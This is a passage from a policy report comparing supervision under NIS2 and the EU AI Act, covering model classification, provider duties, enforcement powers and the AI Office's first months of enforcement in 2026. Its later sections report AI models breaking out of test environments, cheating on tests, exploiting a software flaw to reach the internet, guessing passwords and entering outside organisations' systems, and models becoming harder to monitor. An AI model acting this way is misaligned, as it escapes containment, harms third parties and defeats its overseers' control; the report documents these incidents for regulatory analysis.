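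The objection is that a company's chance of being checked now depends as much on which member state it is in as on its class. Two food manufacturers that supply the same supermarkets may face very different costs, and attackers can get into the supermarkets' systems through the one that nobody checks. The Commission appears to share some of this worry, since it expects the amendments to help "level the playing field" on supervision, but its proposals are modest. ENISA would keep a register of all essential and important entities and could recommend joint teams to examine high-risk companies that work across borders.

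The differences in security requirements are harder to defend. A group with subsidiaries in Italy, Hungary and the Czech Republic may have to check the same backup system against three sets of rules, and the extra paperwork does little to improve the backups. The amendments would do more here, because if the Commission set detailed requirements for a sector, governments could not add technical requirements of their own. That would limit the Italian and Czech practice of writing separate lists for each class, unless the Commission wrote two lists itself.

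The differences in supervision could help show whether routine checks improve security. Hungary checks important entities routinely and Germany does not, so in a few years researchers could compare how well food companies in each country can restore their systems after an attack. Simply comparing incidents would reveal little, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Giving the same test to a random sample of companies in each country would be more useful, but authorities would have to measure the same things, and so far they don't even publish the same counts.

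Article 40 of NIS2 requires the Commission to review the directive by 17 October 2027 and every 36 months after that. The review must assess the relevance of an organisation's size and sector, which help determine whether it is classed as essential or important. The Commission could assess this better if authorities reported, for each class, how many checks they made, what prompted them and how many serious faults they found. On the current timetable, however, Parliament will vote on moving the size threshold seven months before the review is due.

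## How the AI Act divided general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2025

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. Providers of software for screening job applicants would have had strict duties, and providers of spam filters almost none. A model that could do both jobs, and thousands of others, didn't fit this scheme, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem hard to ignore.

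In June 2023 the European Parliament called for binding duties on every developer of a "foundation model", the usual term then for a general-purpose model. That November the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, attributes the two classes to the need for stricter controls on models with systemic risk.

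The dispute was largely about which developers should have binding duties, which is probably why the AI Act's two classes of models differ mainly in their duties. The argument for two classes in NIS2 was mostly about supervisors' workload.

### How a model enters the upper class

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release (*EU AI Act*, 2024, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation).

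Unlike NIS2, which classifies organisations, the AI Act classifies models. One company can therefore have a flagship model in the upper class and a small model in the lower one, and a start-up with forty employees can provide a systemic-risk model. In this report, "ordinary model" means a general-purpose model outside the upper class.

A model belongs in the upper class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. Under Recital 111, that total includes the main training run and the computation that developers use to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release.

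A common rule of thumb puts the main run at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just below the threshold. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10²⁴ operations on artificial data and fine-tuning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

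The computation threshold is less decisive than a NIS2 size limit. A model trained with less computation still belongs in the upper class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a model above the threshold may be much less capable than they are. Recital 111 calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities, but how well it approximates them is still disputed. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate, whereas changing the NIS2 size limits requires a new directive.

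The Commission can also designate a model individually. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
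- the number of business users and other users.

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still weigh this alongside the other criteria, so a widely used model with modest capabilities does not enter the upper class automatically.

### Notification and the right to object

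Article 52 requires a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission within two weeks, which can start as soon as the provider knows that the model will meet this condition. A developer that has planned a training run well above 10²⁵ operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run has finished, and the AI Office can learn of the model months before the public does. If the Commission learns of a model that its provider has not reported, it may designate the model itself.

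The provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider could show that its model lags far behind the leading ones on difficult tests despite expensive training. An argument that the model had few customers or good safety filters would probably fail. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

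A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an individual designation after six months, if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

Companies have less room to object to their classification under NIS2, but they also have less to gain by objecting. A developer that wins its argument under Article 52 of the AI Act avoids a whole set of duties, so it has much more reason to object.

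### Duties for all providers and for systemic-risk models

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. It must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
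- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model openly, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model do harmful things. They must assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect their models and the supporting physical infrastructure against attack.

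Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of an ordinary model does not have to report any of them under these articles. This is a large difference from NIS2, which requires important entities to report incidents and gives their supervisors few other ways to learn of problems. The AI Office has to find out about failures of ordinary models from people other than their providers.

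Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office

Article 55 leaves open how to evaluate a model and how much to tell the AI Office about the results. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplies much of this detail. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of systemic-risk models.

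Providers of ordinary models send the AI Office very little unless asked. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they prepare documentation and hand it over on request. Providers of systemic-risk models send much more information. The table combines the notification required by Article 52 with the commitments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

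| When | What the provider sends |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the condition for the upper class, or of knowing that the model will meet it | Notification |
| Within five business days of confirming or updating it | Safety and Security Framework |
| By the day of release | Safety and Security Model Report |
| Within five business days of confirming a change | Updated Model Report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Updated Model Report |
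| Two to 15 days after learning of the model's role in a serious incident | Initial incident report |

The Framework describes how the company manages risk in general. In it, the company defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the Framework to the AI Office, so the Office might first see a new Framework about a week before the model comes out.

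The Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It describes its tests and their results, its safeguards and their limits, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. These examples help officials judge whether the company has interpreted its test scores correctly.

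No official has to approve the report. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it may deliver the report on the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Act's stricter rules for some high-risk AI systems, which an outside body has to assess before they enter the market. Supervision of general-purpose models, like supervision of power companies under NIS2, does not involve licensing.

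The six-monthly update is the closest thing in the Code to a routine check. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is about as safe as one already assessed. Outside this schedule, the company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines its case for safety, such as a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

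Deadlines for incidents depend on the harm. The initial report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

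While the incident is unresolved, the company reports again at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. NIS2 sets an earlier first deadline, requiring an early warning within 24 hours. The short deadline makes sense for an attack that may be spreading to other hospitals, while it can take days to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

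Outside evaluators provide some check on the company's account. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories must also attach any available reports from evaluators who tested the model, or justify not having used any. But the company selects the evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat selected their auditors. The Code requires the company to publish its selection criteria and explain its choice, but this is a weaker safeguard than having the AI Office choose.

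### Signing the Code as a form of lighter supervision

Much of this reporting comes from the Code, not the Act. If the provider of a systemic-risk model has not signed the Code, it must still notify the Commission, report serious incidents and publish its training summary. It must also show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Articles 52 to 55 do not require it to send a full safety report by release day or every six months after that.

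The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent large developer that has not signed it, according to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail.

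Here the AI Act comes close to the NIS2 method. Two companies with equally capable models have the same legal duties, but the one less willing to report on itself can expect closer questioning. Under NIS2, scrutiny depends instead on the harm a company's failure could do. Belgium's voluntary assessments for important entities resemble the AI Act's approach, but a Belgian certificate brings a presumption of compliance, while signing the Code does not, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

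### Which powers cover which models

The Act gives the Commission the powers below and has the AI Office carry out the work.

| Article | Power or procedure | Ordinary models | Systemic-risk models | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Exclusive supervision and enforcement | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 89 | Monitoring of compliance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 90 | Alert from the scientific panel | Yes | Yes | The panel has reason to suspect a risk or a wrong classification |
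| 91 | Request for information | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 92(1)(a) | Evaluation to assess compliance | Yes | Yes | Information from an Article 91 request is insufficient |
| 92(1)(b) | Evaluation to investigate systemic risk | No | Yes | Nothing, though an alert may prompt it |
| 93(1)(a) | Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Yes | Yes | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 93(1)(b) | Request to reduce a systemic risk | In practice no | Yes | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
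| 93(1)(c) | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Yes | Yes | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fines | Yes | Yes | The Commission finds an intentional or negligent failure |

Central enforcement under Article 88 avoids the differences between national supervisors that NIS2 has produced. National authorities can still ask the Commission to use its powers. An authority investigating recruitment software might do so if it needed to know how the underlying model was trained to finish its investigation.

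Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor all providers, and under Recital 162 it is expected to investigate possible breaches on its own initiative. Article 89 also gives one group, companies that build products on a model, the right to complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. These companies are well placed to notice errors in the provider's documentation, but they also depend on the provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires them to identify themselves, which may put some off. People who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously.

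The scientific panel's alerts under Article 90 look most like a NIS2 trigger. The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can alert the Office if it has reason to suspect that any general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the upper class. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A NIS2 authority has no such deadline for responding to a tip.

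An alert can also lead the Commission to change a model's class. If the panel suspected that a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations performed as well as the leading ones, the Commission could investigate and designate it. Article 55 would then apply, and the AI Office could evaluate the model for systemic risk. But none of the Commission's powers depends on an alert, and Recital 163 describes alerts as supporting the AI Office's own monitoring.

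### Requests for information

Article 91 contains the broadest of the proactive powers. Even without suspecting a breach, the Commission may ask any provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

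The provider of an ordinary model is more open to information requests than an important entity under NIS2, which authorities can investigate only after some sign of non-compliance. The AI Office can ask the developer of a small translation model for its technical documentation at any time, without such a sign. It could even send the same questions to every provider once a year.

The AI Office can choose whether to do so. Christoph argues that asking all signatories to show how they meet their commitments would create a routine baseline and expose gaps early, while waiting for a specific failure would signal a reactive approach. Article 91 permits both, and also allows the AI Office to start with a "structured dialogue", a discussion with the provider before any formal request. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls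 its informal technical compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice".

### The two grounds for evaluating a model

When evaluating a model under Article 92, the Commission can go beyond reviewing documents and demand access to the model itself, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The article left the detailed procedure to a further regulation, which followed in 2026.

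The compliance ground, in point (a), covers both classes. It applies when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies. That could happen even if the provider answered honestly and completely, if only a test of the model would settle the question. The condition does not depend on the likelihood of a breach, so it is not a trigger in the NIS2 sense.

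Point (b), the systemic-risk ground, covers only the upper class. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. Christoph's summary mentions only the alert, but the words "in particular" make the alert an example, not a requirement. The article's wording would allow the AI Office to test a systemic-risk model chosen at random, much as a NIS2 authority can carry out random checks on essential entities.

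The AI Office can test a systemic-risk model without first requesting documents, but it must request them before testing an ordinary model. This is where the AI Act most clearly reflects NIS2's split between proactive and reactive supervision.

Suppose the developer of a systemic-risk model and the developer of another general-purpose model both overstate how often their models refuse dangerous requests. The AI Office could test the systemic-risk model immediately, but it would have to send the other developer a request for information and wait for the answer. A vague answer would delay the test by a few weeks. The compliance ground would be weakest if the developer sent detailed, convincing but false test results, because the AI Office might have difficulty arguing that the information was insufficient and might see no reason to look further.

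### Measures and fines

Article 93(a) lets the Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires many non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU), but not Article 55. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to request better protection under Article 55 if a developer neglects the cybersecurity of a systemic-risk model. It would probably have to evaluate the model first, show serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and then request a remedy under point (b). The omission may be a drafting slip, since Recital 164 refers to enforcing "the obligations" through such requests without excluding any (Springlex, 2024).

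Point (c) has no equivalent in NIS2 for important entities. It lets the Commission ask a provider in either class to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, so the most severe enforcement measures are available for ordinary models too. Withdrawing an ordinary model would presumably be disproportionate in most cases. Recall also has limited effect on an openly released model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

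Providers of systemic-risk models have an additional way to end a case. If they offer commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can offer remedies without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The fines in Article 101 have one ceiling for both classes, where T is worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

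Maximum fine: max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million, as in NIS2. At a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, compared with at least €20 million for an essential entity and at least €14 million for an important one under NIS2.

The maximum fine is also the same for four kinds of failure: breaking the relevant rules, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. If the maximum were lower for withholding documents, a provider could pay less by withholding them than by admitting a serious breach. According to Artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is highly plausible that the fines also cover a failure to notify the Commission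 of a systemic-risk model.

The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine. It must also take account of commitments the provider made under the Code or in a dialogue. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### NIS2 and the AI Act side by side

| | NIS2 | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | Organisations | Models |
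| Main route into the upper class | Large size and a sector in Annex I | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Individual decisions | Governments can move an organisation up | The Commission can designate a model, and a provider can contest the presumption |
| Duties | The same for both classes | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models |
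| Routine checks by the authority | Random checks and regular audits of essential entities | None prescribed for either class |
| Trigger | Required before any supervision of an important entity | Not required for information requests in either class, or for evaluating systemic-risk models |
| Tests and inspections | Largely the same for both classes once there is a trigger | Direct evaluation of systemic-risk models; evaluation of ordinary models only after insufficient information |
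| Strongest measures | Suspended licences and bans on managers, for essential entities only | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, for both classes |
| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones | €15 million or 3% of turnover for both classes |
| Supervisor | National authorities | AI Office |

The row on routine checks is the most surprising, because the AI Act demands much more of systemic-risk models than of other general-purpose models but has no counterpart to NIS2's regular audits. It doesn't, for example, require an examination of each systemic-risk model every year or two. Articles 91 and 92 allow the AI Office to set up such a programme but don't oblige it to, so a provider might never be evaluated.

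Providers therefore do most of the proactive work under the AI Act. They notify the Commission before release, test their own models and report serious incidents, and signatories of the Code also submit their Frameworks and Model Reports. The AI Office may know more about a leading model on its release day than a NIS2 authority ever learns about most essential entities, but nearly all of that information comes from the company that wants to sell the model.

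The regular deliverables that ILR requires from essential entities in Luxembourg have the same weakness. A company can describe a backup system that does not work, and an AI developer can report a test that it ran badly or on the wrong version of the model. The random samples in a Model Report and outside evaluators would catch some of these errors. To catch the rest, the AI Office would need to test models itself, including some whose reports raised no concerns.

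## The AI Office's first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

The AI Office gained its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers had been under duties for a year, but until then the Office could not compel them to produce documents, open a model for testing or pay a fine. It relied on what they sent and on informal technical discussions with them about compliance.

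The Office still prefers those dialogues. The European Commission announced that they would continue after August and might intensify, and that the Office might use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The Act doesn't require the Office to try dialogue first, but doing so is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It is also more practical here than under NIS2, because the AI Office supervises few enough companies to talk to many of them regularly.

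### Three channels for outsiders

The Office also opened three channels for outsiders to report problems. The table is based on the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Channel | Who can use it | Whose conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
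| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems and of general-purpose models |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The provider of that model |

As worded, the complaint tool covers AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the models inside them. The gap is small when one company makes both, because the AI Office then supervises both. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a developer's own chatbot can complain about the chatbot. But if a publisher suspects a developer of leaving its books out of the summary of a model's training data, its complaint is about the model, and it is less clear where to send it.

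The AI Office can ask questions without a trigger, so these reports mainly help it decide where to look. The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three, because a developer's staff may know that a safety test was badly run or never finished.

### Rules for testing a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines and applies to both classes of model.

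Most outsiders use a model through a programming interface, sending questions and receiving answers. The Commission can demand much more, including access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its testers can inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model, and they can have every level of access that the company's employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify in its decision what it wants and by when.

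The AI Office may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them, or work out what the Office suspected. Without the logs, the provider can't prepare for particular questions, but it still knows that a test is under way, so this is not quite an unannounced inspection.

The Commission can recruit independent experts to run the tests through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, and allowing this may be unavoidable if few people outside the leading companies know how to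 test these models. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the choice. This arrangement is much better than the Code of Practice's, under which developers pick their own evaluators.

Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could block a release if it learned of a serious problem in time. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not expressly mention interim measures and the regulation is supposed to set out procedure.

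The regulation also sets time limits:

- A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
- The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after a breach, or after the breach ends if it is continuing.
- A request for information or for access to a model restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.
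- The Commission then has five years to collect the fine.

The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. A developer may replace a model several times in five years, so a fine could arrive long after anyone has stopped using the model. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. In an interview published by Euractiv on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which is consistent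 with that date.

On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It seems to have been confirming the August requests, not announcing a second round, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already given the same figure on 26 August. Some later reports, including The Star's, make it look as if the requests went out in September.

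Press reports also describe two tracks. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, from a Ukrainian news site, describes one track on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. (Its headline uses the word "inspections" for the requests, which were written questions.) Virkkunen's interview supports this division and shows that the tracks reached different companies.

| | Copyright and transparency | Safety and security |
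|---|---|---|
| Recipients | More than 30 companies | Some developers of the most advanced models |
| How the Commission chose them | They had not published a training summary, or had not answered informal questions about copyright | It left out some developers with which it had already had close contact |
| Subjects | How the company complies with EU copyright law and the duty to summarise its training data | Protection of the model against theft, access for outside evaluators, use of outside safety advice, and monitoring after release |

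It is therefore misleading to say that 30 companies had to explain their safety measures. The Commission did not name the recipients, and it is unclear how many received the safety questions.

Mätzler describes the requests slightly differently, as going to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. He infers from the requests that the Office expected every provider to have classified its models, prepared its documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The two accounts are consistent if some companies received both sets of questions.

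In August, Virkkunen described the security questions as mainly about stopping people or AI systems from stealing a model. Several models had escaped by 9 October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by then Virkkunen was also describing the questions as being about whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. Theft and escape call for some of the same protections, so she may have been describing the same questions with a new emphasis.

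The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers an understatement. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

### How the AI Office learned of the summer's incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two models trying to cheat on the test used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

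OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU under the AI Act, according to the web address of an earlier Euractiv article, so the reporting duty appears to have worked in this case.

Reporting had failed for an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, though the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring it. A prompt report would have shown the Office, about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI's models could get out of their test environments. Even without formal powers, the Office could then have asked OpenAI about this in a dialogue.

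All of these incidents involved outside organisations, any of which might have noticed and gone public. If a model escaped only into its developer's own network, people outside the company would be unlikely to see it. The chance of a signal in the deterrence formula would then depend almost entirely on the developer or its staff.

### What the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews. On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had asked both companies for information about the incidents.

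Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a press report on the Commission's questions, which covered:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

Uuk's newsletter came out in late November, so these questions may be the October ones or a follow-up. They are much more specific than the August questions. The question about the number of incidents is perhaps the most important, because OpenAI had failed to report an incident.

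On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss models escaping control and whether people can still monitor them. Such a meeting is not a formal alert under Article 90.

Public reports on these requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing passwords that it treated as part of the exercise. The Office may have been satisfied with what Google told it, or may have asked questions that never became public.

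### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers believe the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which makes it hard to apply to a model that nobody can buy yet.

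The Act's wording gives the lawyers a good argument, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. The Act's remedies also suit products better than experiments, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little if only its developer can use it.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Article 52 supports this, since a developer may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends. This suggests that the Act applies in some way to unreleased models. But a duty to tell the Commission that a model exists is much narrower than a duty to keep it contained during tests, so Article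 52 doesn't settle the question.

A narrower argument comes from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would then have to show only that the developer had assessed its model's risks badly, not that the Act regulates every experiment.

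Stan describes Sol, one of the OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the market when OpenAI tested it, the research exemption would be much harder to invoke for Sol than for a model still in development.

The Commission's reading seems to serve the law's purpose better, because a risk assessment is most useful before a model's release, and a dangerous model can harm a hospital from inside a laboratory just as it can from a customer's computer. But the lawyers' reading is closer to the definition, and a court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have the least authority over a model in the months when even its developer knows little about what it can do.

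The Office would still have ways to put pressure on developers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that it check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also raised the possibility of cutting a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problem. This would address the cause more directly than a recall, because a company facing a recall can say it has shut down the model and switched to another.

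### Formal cases in preparation

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious in Stanciuc's article of 6 December, saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as already "investigating" the two companies in October. The word is fair in its everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which the implementing regulation requires before a fine. The Commission can ask questions, test a model or request safety measures without opening proceedings, so a delay until January wouldn't stop the AI Office from doing so.

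If the Commission does open proceedings, the dispute over testing will probably be central to each company's response to the preliminary findings.

### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The best source for these figures is her written reply, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

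In late July, Stan gave a lower number, 36 people, for the unit that evaluates models, not the whole Office. The two figures may refer to the same unit at different dates, or Stan may have left out some of the unit's staff.

The Office also gets outside help from the 60-member scientific panel and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing and evaluation. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the Office.

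Forty safety staff for a handful of companies with systemic-risk models would be generous staffing for a NIS2 authority, which may have hundreds or thousands of organisations to supervise. But the workloads are hard to compare, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a company has restored a file from a backup, while a serious test of a frontier model may take a team several weeks, and the developer may release a new version before the team finishes. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office had the legal powers but needed more resources, expertise and political backing to use them quickly.

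### Proactive or reactive in practice

The first four months show how the AI Office has used its freedom to question any provider without a trigger.

| Step | Companies concerned | What came first | Type of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogues, since 2025 | Mainly providers of systemic-risk models | Nothing | Proactive |
| Safety questions, August | Some providers of systemic-risk models | The July incidents, though the questions were general | Mostly proactive |
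| Copyright and transparency questions, August | More than 30 companies | A missing summary or an unanswered informal question | Reactive |
| Questions about incidents, October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents, then inadequate voluntary documents | Reactive |

Supervision of systemic-risk models has been both proactive and reactive. The Office talked to their providers before anything had gone wrong, and in August it asked about matters with no direct link to the break-ins, such as outside evaluation. It is hard to tell how much the July incidents influenced those questions. Most of the pressure since then has been a response to the incidents.

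Supervision of ordinary models has been almost entirely reactive, if Virkkunen described the selection accurately. An authority could have chosen companies the same way under NIS2. This is a sensible way to find missing summaries, because anyone can see that a company has not published one. False summaries are much harder to spot, as is technical documentation that does not reflect what the company actually does.

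In practice, supervision is closer to NIS2 than the text of the Act suggests. Providers in the upper class can expect regular contact with the Office, and the others can expect to hear from it when something is missing. The law doesn't require this pattern, and the Office could change it next year.

### Reliance on companies' own accounts

Even the proactive part of this record consists mostly of companies' descriptions of themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They wanted the Commission to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, and to follow its requests with evaluations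 and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

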